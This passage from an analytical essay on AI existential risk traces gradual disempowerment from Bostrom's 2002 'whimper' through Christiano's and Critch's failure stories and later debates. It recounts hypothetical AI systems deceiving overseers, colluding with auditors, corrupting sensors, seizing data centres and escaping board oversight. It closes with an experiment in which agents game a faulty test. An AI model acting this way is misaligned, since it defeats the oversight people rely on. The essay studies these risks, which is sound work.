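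Mowshowitz had responded soon after the January version appeared. He called gradual disempowerment the baseline scenario, what to expect if nothing more dramatic goes wrong first and developers succeed in making AI that does what its users want. He divided the problem into two phases. People first have to align AI and prevent catastrophic misuse, and then have to stay in control of a world where AI is more capable than they are. He thought the second phase could be over within a few years, and that "gradual" only meant slower than a sudden takeover.

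The economist Tyler Cowen called the argument one of the smarter ones he had seen, but was far from convinced. He asked when humans had ever been in control, and saw no reason to expect AI systems to collude against them. Mowshowitz answered that the paper's argument does not require collusion. He agreed that no single body has ever run the world, but argued that human preferences and decisions have been the main influence on what happens, and that institutions that ignored them too badly eventually broke down. On this account, people stand to lose a diffuse influence that they have never exercised as a group.

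80,000 Hours added gradual disempowerment to its list of pressing world problems, in a profile it labelled exploratory. It said it was very uncertain how likely the various scenarios are, and found them hard to separate from the risk of power-seeking AI and from questions about the moral status of digital minds. It gave several reasons why the problem might be less pressing. Advanced AI might help people solve it, AI that is not scheming might be very unlikely to cause an existential catastrophe, there might be no good solutions, or the outcome might not be so bad. It mainly recommended more research, by historians, economists and political scientists as well as computer scientists.

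The idea also reached the general press. In May 2025 Duvenaud made the case in a Guardian article, which the Guardian Weekly printed as *Will AI make us obsolete?*. He wrote that most big AI laboratories have teams working on AI that escapes supervision, but that people could lose control in a more mundane way, by becoming obsolete. In October 2026 CBS News published *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest to stop*, in which one researcher called the scenario "a civilization-scale problem". The headline suggests that its editors still expected most readers not to know the idea. The next day, the website Futurism published *Experts Warn of Humans Becoming Empty Vessels Controlled by AI*, which reported that people were handing over more and more of their thinking and decisions (Landymore, 2026).

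### The research that followed

The July 2025 workshop, held during ICML, was about the period after artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can do. In the opening talk, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asked whether anyone could compete with "locusts", agents that want to use all available resources to copy themselves as fast as possible. Bostrom had asked much the same about his hobbyists. In *Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria Workshop at ICML 2025*, his notes on the event, Schaeffer (2025) recorded Carlsmith's distinction between two disadvantages of being good. Well-behaved AI may take longer to build or cost more to run, and good values may rule out some actions that would bring an advantage.

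After the workshop, Duvenaud reached much the same conclusion as the paper. Nobody there had proposed an especially plausible way for human interests to remain protected once AGI arrives, and the best plan still seemed to be to "ask AI what to do and hope property rights hold". He did not think humanity was obviously doomed, but he worried that a calm academic event would make outsiders think experts had the problem under control. The University of Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute, where Duvenaud holds a chair, quoted him as saying that the aim was to begin building a new field of research.

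A second workshop followed in San Diego in December 2025. *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Economics, Culture, and Governance* (2025) gave a draft programme that included Korinek on the economics of transformative AI and Beren Millidge on when competition leads to values that people would recognise. *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria* (2026) listed Christiano and Critch among the speakers for the third workshop, in Berkeley in May 2026. Christiano's talk was titled "A typical, reasonably-good future". One question for that meeting was whether any stable political order could preserve human values that give no competitive advantage.

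In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), other researchers looked for early signs of this in real conversations with AI assistants. They studied "situational disempowerment", in which relying on the assistant leaves people with distorted beliefs, or with judgements and actions that do not reflect their own values. The paper links this to the 2025 argument through an intermediate stage, in which people will probably compete with teams of people and AI assistants before they compete with independent AI. If such teams work more efficiently but their output reflects human values less well, much important work could drift away from what people want while humans are still doing part of it. This would weaken alignment earlier than the 2025 argument requires, since institutions would still depend on human labour.

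Some later papers accept the thesis and add to it. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026), for example, focuses on short-sighted policy as a cause. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) instead objects that gradual scenarios, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues and the accumulative account by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, assume that AI will progress without interruption. This is partly true of the 2025 argument, which requires progress to continue only until AI can replace people in most roles. If progress stopped earlier, institutions would still need people, and much of their implicit alignment would survive.

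*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a failure-mode analysis from October 2026, applies a different test to gradual disempowerment than to other existential risks. For other risks, the test is whether people survive with enough of their civilisation and ability to act intact, or can recover them. For gradual disempowerment, it is whether people can keep or regain meaningful control as they delegate more to AI and come to depend on it. By that standard, heavy use of AI is not itself dangerous as long as people still have practical ways to challenge or replace the systems.

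## What the AI accounts kept from the 2002 category and what they changed

Only Kulveit and colleagues, who wrote the latest of the three AI accounts, refer explicitly to Bostrom's whimper. They cite his 2002 paper and quote its passage on whimpers in their discussion of related work, and seem to use the word nowhere else. Christiano used the word in 2019 without naming a source, and Critch did not use it in his 2021 post.

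### The word since 2019

Christiano could have picked up "whimper" from several sources, including Eliot's famous line and Moore, who had explained Bostrom's four names to general readers three years earlier and credited the scheme with "poetic flair". The wording of *What failure looks like* suggests a passing allusion. "Going out with a whimper" appears twice, in quotation marks both times, and Christiano introduced the second use with "We might describe the result as". He pointed to no earlier idea for the whimper, although he called his "bang" an instance of "optimization daemons", AI safety researchers' term for goal-seeking processes that arise unintended inside a larger search.

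Later writers treated the phrase as Christiano's. In 2022, DeepMind's AGI safety team summarised his story in *Threat Model Literature Review*, using "going out with a whimper" for an outcome in which human values no longer shape society's course. The team did not mention Bostrom's category. *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, presents humanity "going out with a whimper" as Christiano's prediction and says that the 2025 argument by Kulveit and his co-authors provides further grounding for it.

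Critch borrowed a different term from Bostrom, "singleton", which he neither defined nor credited to anyone, presumably because he expected his readers to know it. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, he wrote that a singleton could cover the Earth with factories that build more factories. He thought this more likely in a world of many powers, because competition selects for agents that produce things faster. The remark is closer to Bostrom's evolutionary argument than anything in the half of Christiano's post labeled "whimper".

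The 2025 paper cites Christiano's post but not Critch's. It also cites *TASRA*, which retells the Production Web, and a 2020 paper by Critch and David Krueger, who also co-wrote the 2025 paper. Kulveit and colleagues therefore knew Bostrom's category, Christiano's story and at least one version of Critch's. They cite the 2002 category under related work, which shows that they saw a resemblance but not that they built their argument from it.

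### The four accounts side by side

| | Bostrom, 2002 | Christiano's Part I, 2019 | Critch's Production Web, 2021 | Kulveit and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When the loss begins | After a posthuman civilisation arises | In institutions like today's | In companies like today's | In today's economy, culture and states |
| Who loses | Agents who spend anything on unproductive "hobbies" | People in general | Everyone, including company boards | People as workers, consumers and citizens |
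| Main driver | Selection for the most efficient competitors | AI that pursues measurable proxies | Competitive pressure to produce | AI that replaces human labour and thought |
| What they lose | Valued activities, perhaps consciousness | Influence over society's direction | Control, then their lives | Influence, then perhaps basic needs |
| End state | Little or nothing of value remains | Human values are one weak force among many | Humans are extinct and machines carry on | People are marginal, destitute or dead |
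| Why nobody can undo it | Any society that holds back falls behind | Repair is too complex, and the systems resist it | People depend on well-defended companies | Weakened institutions cannot repair one another |
| Remedy | A singleton | Intent alignment | Less competition, and agents that care about human survival | Measurement, limits on AI and stronger human influence |

### What the AI accounts kept

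All four accounts describe a gradual loss, but the meaning of "gradual" has changed. Bostrom meant that the process takes a long time, as in his example of a slow alien conquest. In the AI accounts, "gradual" mostly means that no single event decides the outcome. Christiano's story could take a few years. In Critch's fastest version, factories start to cover the Earth little more than a year after the release of some bargaining software.

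The loss is also irreversible in all four, though people get more chances to prevent it in the AI accounts. Bostrom listed the futility of trial and error among the distinguishing features of existential risks. In Christiano's account, people can improve the proxies by trial and error for a while, so early failures could serve as warnings. But when discussing Part II, Christiano noted that people who are good at fixing small failures may never see a medium-sized one that alarms them.

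In both Bostrom's whimper and Critch's Production Web, competitors that spend resources on anything other than production fall behind. Bostrom's uploads and machine intelligences copy themselves, so a successful trait spreads by inheritance. Most of Critch's companies instead spread their methods by selling software and driving slower rivals out of business, and only the factories in his fastest version reproduce. Kulveit and colleagues use competition to explain why institutions adopt AI, but they attribute the harm to institutions no longer needing people.

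Competition matters much less in Christiano's Part I, where it appears mainly in a remark that any state that slows down will fall behind. Part II contains his nearest equivalent of Bostrom's evolutionary argument. He compared machine learning to "competitive economies or natural ecosystems", which can favour patterns that expand their own influence, such as organisms, corrupt bureaucrats and companies obsessed with growth. Christiano called Part II a bang, but it resembles Bostrom's whimper more closely than Part I does. He also thought that competition might keep these patterns from taking over, whereas Bostrom saw competition as the problem.

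Coordination remains part of the remedy, though on a smaller scale. Bostrom thought that arms races in nanotechnology and the whimper, which he also called "evolution into oblivion", might require a coordinated global strategy even more than nuclear weapons do. According to DeepMind's review, Critch explained in the comments on his post that he saw the central problem as a failure to cooperate on alignment. But neither he nor Kulveit and colleagues asked for a singleton. Their more limited measures leave countries competing with one another, and Bostrom thought such competition might make anything less than a singleton fail.

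Both Bostrom and the 2025 paper distinguish a shrinking share from shrinking absolute holdings, but they give different reasons for the worse outcome. In Bostrom's 2002 account, the hobbyists live on resources they own, so secure property rights protect them from everything except a falling share. Those rights are not enough in the 2025 account, because most people today depend mainly on income from work. A lorry driver with a small flat and no savings loses most of her income when a machine can drive more cheaply. If food and heating then become more expensive, she can end up destitute with all her property rights intact.

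### What they changed

The most obvious change is that the AI accounts begin before any posthuman civilisation, so they do not depend on uploads, interstellar colonists or any change in human nature. They depend instead on AI that can replace or outmanoeuvre people in most of what people do.

This also moves the failure into present-day institutions. In the 2002 paper, the closest thing to an institutional failure with no culprit is a crunch. Bostrom noted that stable arrangements other than a repressive world government might also block progress permanently, since many parts of the world struggle to build institutions that support growth. Technology stalls in that scenario, whereas in all three AI accounts it keeps advancing while people lose their influence over it.

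A deeper change is that the AI accounts are about control as well as value. Bostrom's definition of a whimper asks how much of what we value survives, not who makes the decisions. Two imaginary societies show the difference:

- A friendly superintelligence makes every important decision, and people lead long, happy lives full of art and friendship. Bostrom named a friendly superintelligence as one possible remedy for the whimper, so he could count this society as a success. By the standard of the 2025 paper, its people are disempowered.
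- Technologically enhanced people control all their institutions. Step by step, they vote to replace their games, their music and finally their conscious minds with something more efficient. Nobody took control away from them, but the result is a whimper.

The two kinds of loss would often occur together, because people who cannot influence the future are less likely to get the future they want. Bostrom's definition does not include this premise, however. Critch quoted a 2020 article from AI Impacts about a businessman who makes a deal with a misaligned AI system: "Bob has a great business, AI gets the future". Bob benefits from the deal, but he harms everyone else by helping to give away decisions that affect them.

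Extinction is only partly new in the AI accounts. One of Bostrom's two whimpers is "Killed by an extraterrestrial civilization", and his hobbyists can die out too. But in those cases the victims are our distant, enhanced descendants. In the Production Web, the victims are ordinary humans, and machines they built for business outlive them.

### Placing the stories in Bostrom's four categories

How the three AI stories fit the 2002 scheme depends mainly on whether AI systems can count as posthuman. Bostrom's definition mentions enhanced beings that "we might one day be able to become", which seems to exclude machines that people merely build. But in a footnote about a superintelligence that holds humanity back, he counts it as posthuman unless it is very limited, and his appendix includes machine intelligences in the population of a posthuman world. The table shows the closest category on each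 reading.

| Story | If AI systems can be posthuman | If only enhanced humans can be |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano's Part I | Shriek, or a whimper if things start well and decline | Crunch if people never become posthuman; otherwise a shriek or whimper |
| Critch's Production Web | Whimper | None, though a bang is closest |
| Relative disempowerment | Shriek or whimper, if the lost potential is great enough | Crunch if people never become posthuman; otherwise possibly a whimper |

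Christiano's Part I is more like a whimper than a shriek, because nobody rules and life gets better before it gets worse. Each of Bostrom's named shrieks has a single ruler (an upload, a superintelligence or a world government) whose narrow preferences shape the posthuman world from the start. Part I does resemble his shriek about a badly programmed superintelligence, because the proxies are also faulty goals, but millions of systems pursue them.

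Christiano's scenario fits awkwardly with the timing of a whimper. He wrote that "we" spread through the stars, so people may well become posthuman, but by then they have lost control of their society. If the disaster begins with the loss of control, it comes too early to be a whimper. It could come late enough if it begins when what people value disappears, since that may happen after the expansion into space. Even then, human values would still be one force among many, so they may not have shrunk to the "minuscule degree" in Bostrom's definition.

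**Relative disempowerment** is closest to the case of hobbyists whose property is safe, which Bostrom said may or may not be a whimper. If people stay comfortable but the machine economy permanently prevents them from developing further, the result looks more like a crunch. People can be content in a crunch, as most are in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, Bostrom's literary example. But a crunch usually involves a halt in technological progress, and here the machines go on developing without us.

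The Production Web is the hardest to place, because a machine economy outlives humanity. If that economy counts as posthuman, the story fits the whimper category rather well. An immensely productive civilisation arises, people share in its wealth for a time, and it then develops gradually and irrevocably until nothing they valued is left. If the economy does not count as posthuman, the story has no proper place in the scheme. It is not a crunch, because human life does not continue. It is also a poor match for a bang, which has to be relatively sudden and end all intelligent life that originated on Earth. The decline is gradual, and companies that negotiate, design and build for themselves seem intelligent, whether or not they are alive.

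Bostrom's examples do not resolve this. He listed the superintelligence that turns the solar system into a calculating device as a bang. In a footnote to the list of shrieks, he mentioned that human-made robots might exterminate us in a conventional war, which he thought extremely unlikely. Humans die and machines survive in both cases, yet one appears with the bangs and the other with the shrieks. He may have put the footnote there only for convenience, but the paper gives no rule for such cases.

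Classifying these scenarios by speed is also difficult. Critch described "gray goo", microscopic machines that copy themselves and consume the biosphere, as an even faster version of his self-multiplying factories. Bostrom had listed gray goo as a bang. A fast enough Production Web would therefore also be a bang, even if the process and result stayed the same, but Bostrom did not say how fast it would have to be.

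Bostrom's 2013 classification handles the hard case better, because a sufficiently advanced machine economy could reach technological maturity without us. An economy that contained little of value from the start would be an unconsummated realisation, much like a shriek. One that began well but was bound to degenerate would be an ephemeral realisation, much like the evolutionary whimper.

### How later typologies sorted the stories

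Researchers who classified AI disasters after 2002 mostly sorted them by cause rather than by how much of humanity's potential survives. A category for disasters without a culprit existed before Christiano's post. Critch noted that Turchin and Denkenberger's 2018 classification had described the ascended economy as a scenario with no agent behind it, "created by market forces".

DeepMind's 2022 review covers ten accounts of how misaligned AI could cause an existential catastrophe. The team sorted them by technical cause and by the path from that cause to the catastrophe, as a companion post, *Clarifying AI X-risk*, explains. They used two technical causes. In specification gaming, a system does well by the measure its developers chose but not in the way they intended. In goal misgeneralisation, a system learns a goal that fits its training but is wrong in new situations.

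In eight of the ten accounts, misaligned AI systems that seek power cause the disaster. The typology puts the other two, Christiano's Part I and Critch's Production Web, under specification gaming that leads to disaster through the "interaction of multiple systems", although Critch never used the word "whimper". Part II of Christiano's post is in the larger group, so his whimper (Part I) and his bang (Part II) fall into different categories.

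That placement depended on which interpretation of Christiano's post the team chose to analyse. *Threat Model Literature Review* acknowledges that the post is ambiguous about power-seeking and that his later comments suggest he had it in mind. The team still analysed a version without power-seeking, partly because many people understood the story that way and partly because this version differs most from the other accounts. If they had followed Christiano's comments, Part I would probably have been grouped with the eight, leaving only the Production Web in its category.

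The choice also affected how strong the story looked. The reviewers counted in Part I's favour that many machine-learning systems already learn from easily measured results, and that scientific malpractice and outrage on social media show the same kind of failure. But they doubted that people would be unable to correct the proxies if no AI system was working against them. They also suggested that people might use AI to improve their own reasoning, and that a society run by such systems might not be much worse than one run by shareholders and corrupt officials. They saw fossil fuel companies as a present-day parallel to the Production Web. The reviewers were judging how useful each account was for choosing research projects, not how likely it was.

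Grouping the two stories together hides a difference in the machines' goals. The systems in Part I pursue measures such as reported safety and satisfaction, which give them some reason to keep people alive and apparently content. Critch's companies pursue production, and they have no such reason once they no longer need customers or permission. This explains why people can survive Part I but not the Production Web. The difference could put the stories in separate categories in Bostrom's scheme, but it doesn't matter in DeepMind's because both stories have the same cause and path.

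The results of one scheme therefore cannot confirm or refute those of the other. DeepMind's researchers grouped the two stories because they saw a common mechanism, but this grouping is not evidence that either story is a whimper in Bostrom's sense.

### Continuity or a shared quotation

The later accounts arguably continue Bostrom's argument. Kulveit and colleagues cite it, and Critch used both the word "singleton" and the idea that competition selects for faster producers. Christiano also knew the older debate, and in 2013 he had developed a version of the reply that hobbyists could compete first and enjoy the results later. That plan works only if the competing machines stay faithful to the hobbyists' values, but in Part I of his 2019 post the machines pursue proxies instead. The post can be read as describing how Christiano's own answer to the evolutionary whimper could fail, although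 he did not make that connection in it.

Christiano's use of "bang" is the main evidence that he and Bostrom merely share a quotation from Eliot. Bostrom's bangs end in extinction, whereas Christiano's leaves influence-seeking AI systems in control and need not kill anyone, which is closer to a shriek by the 2002 definitions. Christiano's "whimper" doesn't fit Bostrom's scheme either, because it describes a decline that starts before posthumanity. It is simpler to suppose that Christiano used the two words as Eliot did, for a loud ending and a quiet one.

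The later authors could also have found these ideas elsewhere. Critch's list of forerunners includes Alexander's essays on Moloch and the ascended economy but not Bostrom's paper. The idea that competition can produce results nobody wants is also common in economics, so two authors could share it without having a common source.

Christiano probably took his label from the poem or from everyday speech. The idea itself descends partly from the 2002 category, though the link becomes explicit only in 2025. Critch's account has the most similar driver but does not use the word "whimper", so the name is a poor guide to which arguments carry over. Evidence that digital minds would keep their love of music and games would weaken Bostrom's case but would not help a city whose police systems have learned to hide crime. A perfect measure of crime would rescue that city but would not help Bostrom's hobbyists,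 who know exactly what they value and lose out because they spend money on it.

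## Would AI that serves its owners prevent the outcome?

Critch's Production Web ends with automated companies killing everyone, including their own shareholders and board members. Several readers of *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* objected that software that did what its owners wanted would never do this. If they are right, the AI in the story lacks intent alignment, and solving that problem for each system would prevent the slow failure too. Critch argued that everyone could still die even if every company had AI that served it fairly well. The two sides debated this in the comments on his post in 2021, and a similar debate began in 2025 over gradual disempowerment.

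### The critics' case

Vanessa Kosoy pointed out that the management assistants and automated businesses in the stories do not pursue the goals of the people who own or use them. These looked to Kosoy like ordinary alignment failures. A world with many AI systems raises some further problems, such as systems serving different people and together exhausting a shared resource, but Kosoy did not see those problems in Critch's descriptions.

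Kosoy also thought that aligning each system with its own user might largely solve the problem of cooperation between systems. People whose AI was aligned with them but uncooperative could ask it to design a cooperative successor. Uncooperative systems would also have a reason to make themselves cooperative if they saw even a small chance that the others would do the same. Kosoy called this plausible and said it needed more research.

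Christiano asked how the goal of benefiting shareholders disappears. A company that served its shareholders would also automate, trade with other automated companies and produce as efficiently as possible, so from the outside it would look much like a member of the Production Web. It would differ in what it did with the proceeds. Christiano accepted that competition makes companies produce and save a great deal, but he did not see why it would stop them from eventually giving the owners what they want. He added that Critch's argument seemed to apply just as well to humans trading with one another.

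In the story, board members cannot tell whether their company is serving people or only appeasing them. Christiano's sharpest question was why an aligned chief executive would not sit down with the board and explain. Even if none of the companies were getting what they wanted, he argued, an aligned one would be glad to describe the situation because it would want human help in avoiding a disaster. He made a similar point about the ending, where the machines still get their factories and electricity. If they were working for people, they would put the same effort into securing food and oxygen once these ran short.

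Another commenter doubted that companies have the right goal even today, because managers try to maximise the value of the shares, not the welfare of the people who hold them. For example, a company might raise its share price by polluting a river that its shareholders drink from. On this view, an AI could serve a company's official goal perfectly and still harm the company's shareholders.

### Advisers who would warn governments

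Carl Shulman applied the critics' argument to states. By his figures, the US economy was over $20 trillion and China's over $14 trillion, out of a world economy of over $130 trillion. States this powerful already regulate companies and invade small countries for reasons much less serious than imminent extinction. He argued that if alignment worked well enough that a government's own AI would not blatantly lie about what was coming, its advisers would tell it that unregulated competition would kill the country's leaders along with everyone else.

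Shulman thought the major powers were few enough to strike a bargain and strong enough to accept a large economic cost while staying ahead of smaller rivals. He expected them to act as they have in avoiding nuclear war, rather than as they have on climate change, where action requires more altruism. He concluded that reasonably effective one-to-one alignment would remove a "supermajority" of the risk. He thought competition mattered mainly because it would lead people to give badly aligned AI enough freedom to cause a catastrophe.

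He said AI could upset this by letting tiny firms and countries match the superpowers before the superpowers could stop them, which would leave too many parties to bargain with. He also accepted that the United States and China might wreck the world by knowingly taking enormous risks, though he thought they probably would not. Critch was less confident. He estimated at least a 10% chance this century of a race in which two or more cultures keep giving up control over their technology until humanity dies out, and at most about a 3% chance of a takeover by a single power.

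One participant tested Shulman's view with a version of the Flash War in which nobody knowingly gambles. Leaders hand military decisions to AI systems that they wrongly believe are good at making them. The systems make automatic threats and convince their leaders, in good faith, that this is the best strategy. Then something triggers the threats, and the war moves too fast for anyone to step in. Shulman found it implausible that leaders would hand over so much, irreversibly, to such incompetent systems, and he expected AI that powerful to be decent at forecasting the danger. The participant replied that leaders might see AI outperform them in many other fields and assume it was good at this one too. Shulman's argument therefore requires advisers to be competent as well as honest, because an honest adviser can only warn of dangers it foresees.

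### How boards give up their check-ins

Critch replied that his critics were treating alignment as all-or-nothing, while he saw it as a matter of degree. In his scenario, the automated chief executive starts out highly aligned with its board. Board members review its decisions and correct its course at regular "alignment check-ins".

The check-ins slow the company down, and rivals that hold fewer of them pull ahead, so the board tells the chief executive to act without waiting for approval. It may warn the board that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely, but the board tells it to go ahead anyway. Each board approves every step of its own company's decline while wishing the others would stop, but neither the boards nor their AI systems manage to agree on a limit. Critch cited antitrust law, which restricts deals between competitors, as one obstacle to such an agreement.

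This partly answers Christiano. The chief executive explains the danger early on, when the loss seems worth accepting, but later it is moving too fast for such conversations. Critch agreed that the outcome is a failure of bargaining and said he should have made that clearer in the post. He thought companies would find it easy to cooperate on a simple objective such as production but hard to cooperate on a complex one such as protecting human values, so the simple objective would gradually win.

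Christiano was willing to talk about degrees of alignment, but he called this chief executive misaligned by any standard. He said that an AI that keeps people happy from day to day while drifting further from what they really want is a central example of what alignment researchers are trying to avoid. He said the same of an AI that behaves well only when someone can check, while knowing that its actions will lead to that person's death.

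He also thought it was contradictory for Critch to expect companies to put great effort into alignment because it pays, yet tell a story in which their owners end up with nothing. Critch replied that companies will start using AI once it is reliable enough to give its owner an advantage. People would need it to be more reliable than that to survive in a world where everybody uses it.

Much of this disagreement is about words, since both men were describing the same machine. Another commenter suggested that it also depends on a factual question, how much work a check-in takes. If one team can do it in a couple of days, the AI was only slightly misaligned to begin with, and competition is mostly to blame when boards stop checking in. If it takes much of the effort that went into training the system, the AI was never well aligned. The commenter guessed that Christiano expected check-ins to become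 much harder as AI grew more capable, and that Critch expected them to stay fairly easy but become uncompetitive.

### Do small shortfalls compound?

To show why "almost aligned" is not good enough, Critch compared two sums. The number 1 multiplied by itself a million times is still 1. Doing the same with 0.9999 gives

0.9999^1,000,000 ≈ 3.7 × 10^−44,

or about 4 in 10^44. Half of the original value has gone after roughly 6,900 multiplications. Critch offered the sum as a warning against rounding numbers up to 1, and not as a model of an economy. But his reply depends on small shortfalls adding up, so it is worth asking when they would.

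The figure can be read as describing a million separate decisions, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of going wrong. On average, about 100 would go wrong, and the chance that none does is 4 in 10^44. That is alarming only if a single bad decision is fatal. The decisions also would not be independent. If thousands of companies run copies of the same model, its mistakes will tend to occur together. This makes it far more likely than 4 in 10^44 that there are no mistakes at all, but it also makes many simultaneous failures more likely.

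Critch's story fits another reading better, in which each step keeps 99.99% of the alignment left by the previous step. Alignment would end near zero only if the errors all reduced it. A million errors of 0.0001, each equally likely to help or harm, would typically produce a net change of only about 0.1.

The calculation also assumes that nobody repairs the losses. If each step loses 0.01% of the remaining alignment while corrections restore a fixed share, r, of the gap to perfect alignment, the level settles at r/(r + 0.0001), where losses and repairs balance.

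| Share of the gap repaired at each step | Level at which alignment settles |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| 0.01% | 50% |
| 0.1% | about 91% |
| 1% | about 99% |

These numbers are invented, but they show that modest repair is enough to stop the decline. Independent multiplication is a fair model only of a system that nobody corrects. In Critch's story the check-ins are the repairs, so his argument depends on boards giving them up, not on the arithmetic. An AI that was aligned well enough might also repair itself by moving closer to perfect alignment, but Critch doubted that many systems would start close enough.

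### Christiano's story with a similar ending

On 7 April 2021, a week after Critch's post, Christiano published *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, which he called similar to Critch's in many ways. "Outer" refers to the goal that people set in training, rather than another goal a system might pick up along the way. The machines in this story learn to do what their training rewards, which is producing results that people will judge good in hindsight.

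AI comes to run factories, shipping, construction, investment and the purchase of weapons. People can no longer follow the reasons for its decisions, so they judge it by results, and failures soon follow. One financial adviser puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme. A factory colludes with its auditors to report nonexistent revenue. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city as long as messages from the city can be faked to look fine.

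People respond sensibly by penalising AI for fraud that comes to light later, auditing the auditors, and adding satellites and hundreds of cameras. This works for a long time, and people become healthier and happier by every measure they have. But machines gradually take over building the sensors and enforcing the rules. People also train watchdog systems to tell them what to fear, but these systems can always come up with something frightening, so the public stops listening. In the end the machines corrupt the sensors, seize the data centres, fill the records with good news, and stop or kill anyone who might interfere.

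The plot resembles Part I of Christiano's 2019 post, but its society tries much harder to repair its measurements. In the comments he insisted that every machine in the story is misaligned. Each is trying to make things look good, and together they succeed. None is trying to help people and failing because of how the others behave. He believed that intent alignment would be enough to prevent the Production Web, though not every danger from AI.

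Competition still matters in Christiano's story. For a while people could shut the whole system down, but a country that did so alone would become militarily irrelevant. When a reader suggested using AI negotiators to arrange an international halt, Christiano agreed that this might be the easiest way to avoid the failure. Rohin Shah, who commented on both stories, thought that each requires failures of both alignment and coordination, and that neither story would be very plausible if people solved either problem. He guessed that technical researchers would do slightly more good by working on alignment than on coordination, but that their own interests should matter more to the choice.

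Christiano did not offer the story as a forecast. In it, alignment is harder, society is more competent and the outcome is worse than he expected, and he placed it at around the 10th to 20th percentile on each count. He thought AI would quite possibly learn some other goal, in which case the failure would usually come earlier. He also expected people to have more time than in the story, where the world goes from slightly strange to unrecognisable in about three years. His own guess was anywhere from three to thirty.

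### Whom the AI would serve

*Gradual Disempowerment* goes further than Critch did and states that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions would not be sufficient. Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, and thought humans would be unlikely to survive the process for long even if each AI served its user and developer. In the LessWrong discussion of his essay, one participant called the current technical plans necessary but not sufficient. Another disagreed and pointed to corrigibility, which means that an AI system lets people correct it or turn it off. Corrigible AI would still allow problems to be fixed, but someone would have to order the fixes.

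A few days after the paper came out, its lead author, Kulveit (2025), borrowed the term "shell game" in *Gradual Disempowerment Shell Games and Flinches* for a common response to its argument, in which the hard part of the problem is always somewhere else. Someone told that workers will lose their economic power says that the state will redistribute the money. If told that the state may stop depending on its citizens, they appeal to culture and democracy. If told that culture may drift as well, they go back to the economy or the government. Each answer is reasonable by itself, but Kulveit replied with the paper's point that all three systems weaken together.

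Kulveit wrote that alignment researchers often told him future aligned AI will either solve the problem or be unable to save us anyway. Shulman's argument about advisers is a version of this idea. Kulveit replied that the most capable AI will probably not faithfully represent any particular person, because a powerful company or government will have created it, and by then weaker AI will already have changed what those institutions want. He also wrote about why people avoid his argument, which is a separate question from whom the AI will serve. One reader answered that most of them find the argument unlikely after hearing a short summary. Kulveit admitted that he did not know what was really going on.

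In August 2025, Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* made the critics' case in more detail. Davidson argued that the convincing versions of the thesis either depend on misaligned AI or leave a small group of humans in charge. People who lose their wages may be in trouble, but some humans will still own capital, and AI can invest it for them. The main states and AI companies have only dozens of leaders between them, and if alignment is solved, those leaders can have truthful AI assistants that tell them where their rivalry is heading. Davidson could not see why they would then compete so fiercely that they lost control. He guessed that all humans being disempowered despite solved alignment was ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

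He also doubted that AI could remain slightly misaligned for long. Millions of AI researchers, thinking more than 100 times as fast as people, would have years to work on the problem. Either they would be aligned enough to make progress, and their successors would be better at the same work, or they would be too misaligned to make any, perhaps because they were sabotaging the work. Critch's boards face the opposite trend, with repair becoming rarer over time.

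Kulveit answered Davidson by asking what "aligned" meant. He agreed that the problem would disappear if the word meant carrying out what humanity would want after ideal reflection. But he was using it in a more ordinary sense, in which AI does what its developer wants and settles conflicts between those wants without doing anything egregious.

He also asked whom a government's AI would be aligned to. If it served the state as an institution, officials would end up approving decisions they had not really made. He compared this to Britain, where the tax authority still collects revenue in the name of a king who has almost no say over it. If the AI instead served one person, such as the president, a republic would become a personal dictatorship.

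A reader thought this example proved the opposite, because English kings did not lose their powers unnoticed. Charles I fought Parliament and was executed, and James II lost his throne. Later kings gave way peacefully, with those precedents and the fate of Louis XVI in mind. The equivalent would be AI seizing some countries by force and the others then surrendering. Davidson asked why officials would not see the change coming and adjust the AI's goals, and why an AI that served the state would not protect its people, as states formally promise to do.

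Other exchanges narrowed the disagreement more. One of Kulveit's co-authors asked why political leaders today so often choose bad advisers and listen to them. Davidson replied that advisers might well fail to give enough warning of a future that was merely much worse than it could have been, but he found this less plausible if everyone was going to die. Shulman's argument is limited in the same way, because it relies on leaders wanting to survive. Relative disempowerment need not threaten their lives or comfort, so they might not act even on a clear warning.

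Another co-author imagined leaders who knowingly accept an eventual AI takeover in exchange for a hundred years of wealth and power. The same co-author expected safe AI to perform so much worse than unsafe AI that competition would keep people from using it even when they knew how to build it. Christiano could still call the resulting systems misaligned, but alignment research alone would not have prevented them. Critch had described a related case in 2021, in which a faction that cares more about power than about human survival gains influence within a culture. The faction's AI does what the faction wants, and the danger comes from the faction's goals.

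Davidson also tried to build the strongest case against his own view. In his scenario, companies can make truthful AI, but customers prefer AI that flatters them and their political side. Truthful models make the companies look bad, so the companies stop offering them, and in time even their own staff have no source of warnings. He found this case more convincing than he had expected, but he still did not think the risk was large, because AI has to be truthful wherever people can check it, and that truthfulness might carry over to what they can't check.

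### An experiment on agents that behave well alone

Almost all of this is argued from imagined cases, but there is now some experimental evidence on one part. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested whether AI agents that rarely cheat when working alone start to cheat among other agents. He ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them copies of one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

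Each agent received a programming problem with one incorrect test, which every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy a test and told agents to report any task they could not complete, so an honest agent either failed the test or reported the task. In the team experiments, agents could also read a shared record of their teammates' code, usually labeled to show whether the system had accepted it.

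| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, working alone | 7% |
| An empty team record, and a statement that code passing the tests is accepted | 33% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |

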